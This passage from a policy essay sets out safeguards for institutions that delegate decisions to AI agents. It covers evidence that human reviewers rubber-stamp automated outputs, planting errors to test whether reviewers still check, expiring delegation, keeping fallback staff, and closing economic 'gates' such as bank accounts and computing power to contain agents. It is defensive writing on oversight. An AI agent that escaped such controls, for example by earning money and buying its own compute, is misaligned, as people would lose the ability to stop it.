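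**Reserved decisions.** Reserving a decision for people is meant to protect their authority, whereas asking a user to approve a large purchase protects her money. Reservation therefore suits choices such as imprisoning somebody, using lethal force or changing what agents may do. The evidence on human review is discouraging. When Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, clerks changed the result in only 0.58% of cases. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight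 required and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

When reviewers rarely change the software's recommendations, they may have stopped thinking, or the software may be right. An office can test whether they are still checking by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. Airport scanners already show staff images of fictional weapons to keep them alert and measure their performance. If an office plants 200 errors a year, catching 150 would show that reviewers are really checking, while catching only 20 would show that they aren't.

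Reviews also need enough time. Reviewing a million cases a year at ten minutes each takes about 100 full-time staff. An office that keeps only 20 can give each case two minutes, or select 200,000 cases and give each the full ten. Reviewing fewer cases thoroughly is probably better, as long as the office also checks a random sample of the rest. Courts can help prevent token reviews. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so a bank clerk's signature doesn't exempt the score from the rules on automated decisions.

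Delegation to agents can be set to expire. A council could let agents decide parking permits for two years, after which the job returns to staff unless councillors vote to renew. But renewal can become a habit. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 more than 40 times. A council may also renew because replacing the agent costs too much. Suppose a flawed agent's errors cost the council £5 million a year, but replacing it would cost £20 million because nobody else can do the work. Replacing it would avoid only £10 million in errors over the next two years, so the council keeps it. If switching cost £3 million, the council would refuse to renew.

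The ability to manage without agents is the most important of these safeguards, because expiry dates and human vetoes are of little use without it. An office that once had 400 caseworkers might keep 60, at a cost of £2.7 million a year if each costs £45,000, and have them handle a random 15% of cases by hand. Keeping staff in practice matters as much as keeping enough of them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

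An institution may be able to restrict agents without switching everything off. Donnat describes access to the economy as a set of gates, such as bank accounts, computing power and legal standing, which authorities can close separately. The danger of opening one gate depends on which others are open. For example, an agent with a bank account is easier to stop if it can't also earn money and buy its own computing power.

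**Broad ownership.** Suppose AI companies earn $3 trillion a year and a public fund owns a fifth of them. The fund could pay 300 million people $2,000 each a year. At 20 times earnings, its stake would cost $12 trillion, so a government that expects profits to grow faster than investors expect should buy early. If people own the shares individually, many will sell. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, but many sold them cheaply and ownership soon became concentrated. A state fund prevents this but gives politicians control of the money. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but the governor halved it in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. Under either arrangement, people can influence what the companies do only if they also direct how their shares are voted, and giving those votes to AI agents would bring back the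 problems of delegated voting.

**Measures of influence.** Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. It is hard to decide which decisions count as made by AI. If a manager approves an agent's plan in ten seconds, the company can report a human decision. Testing whether people can change a result would be more informative. Testers could submit 1,000 well-founded objections to automated decisions each year and count how many succeed. A fall in the success rate from 60% one year to 50% the next would be far too large to be chance.

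Nobody knows how much influence people can lose before it becomes hard to recover, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question. An institution can still decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. For example, if reviewers miss more than half of the planted errors, the agents' authority could lapse until the reviewers do better. The 60 remaining caseworkers would meanwhile take over the claims, starting with the urgent ones.
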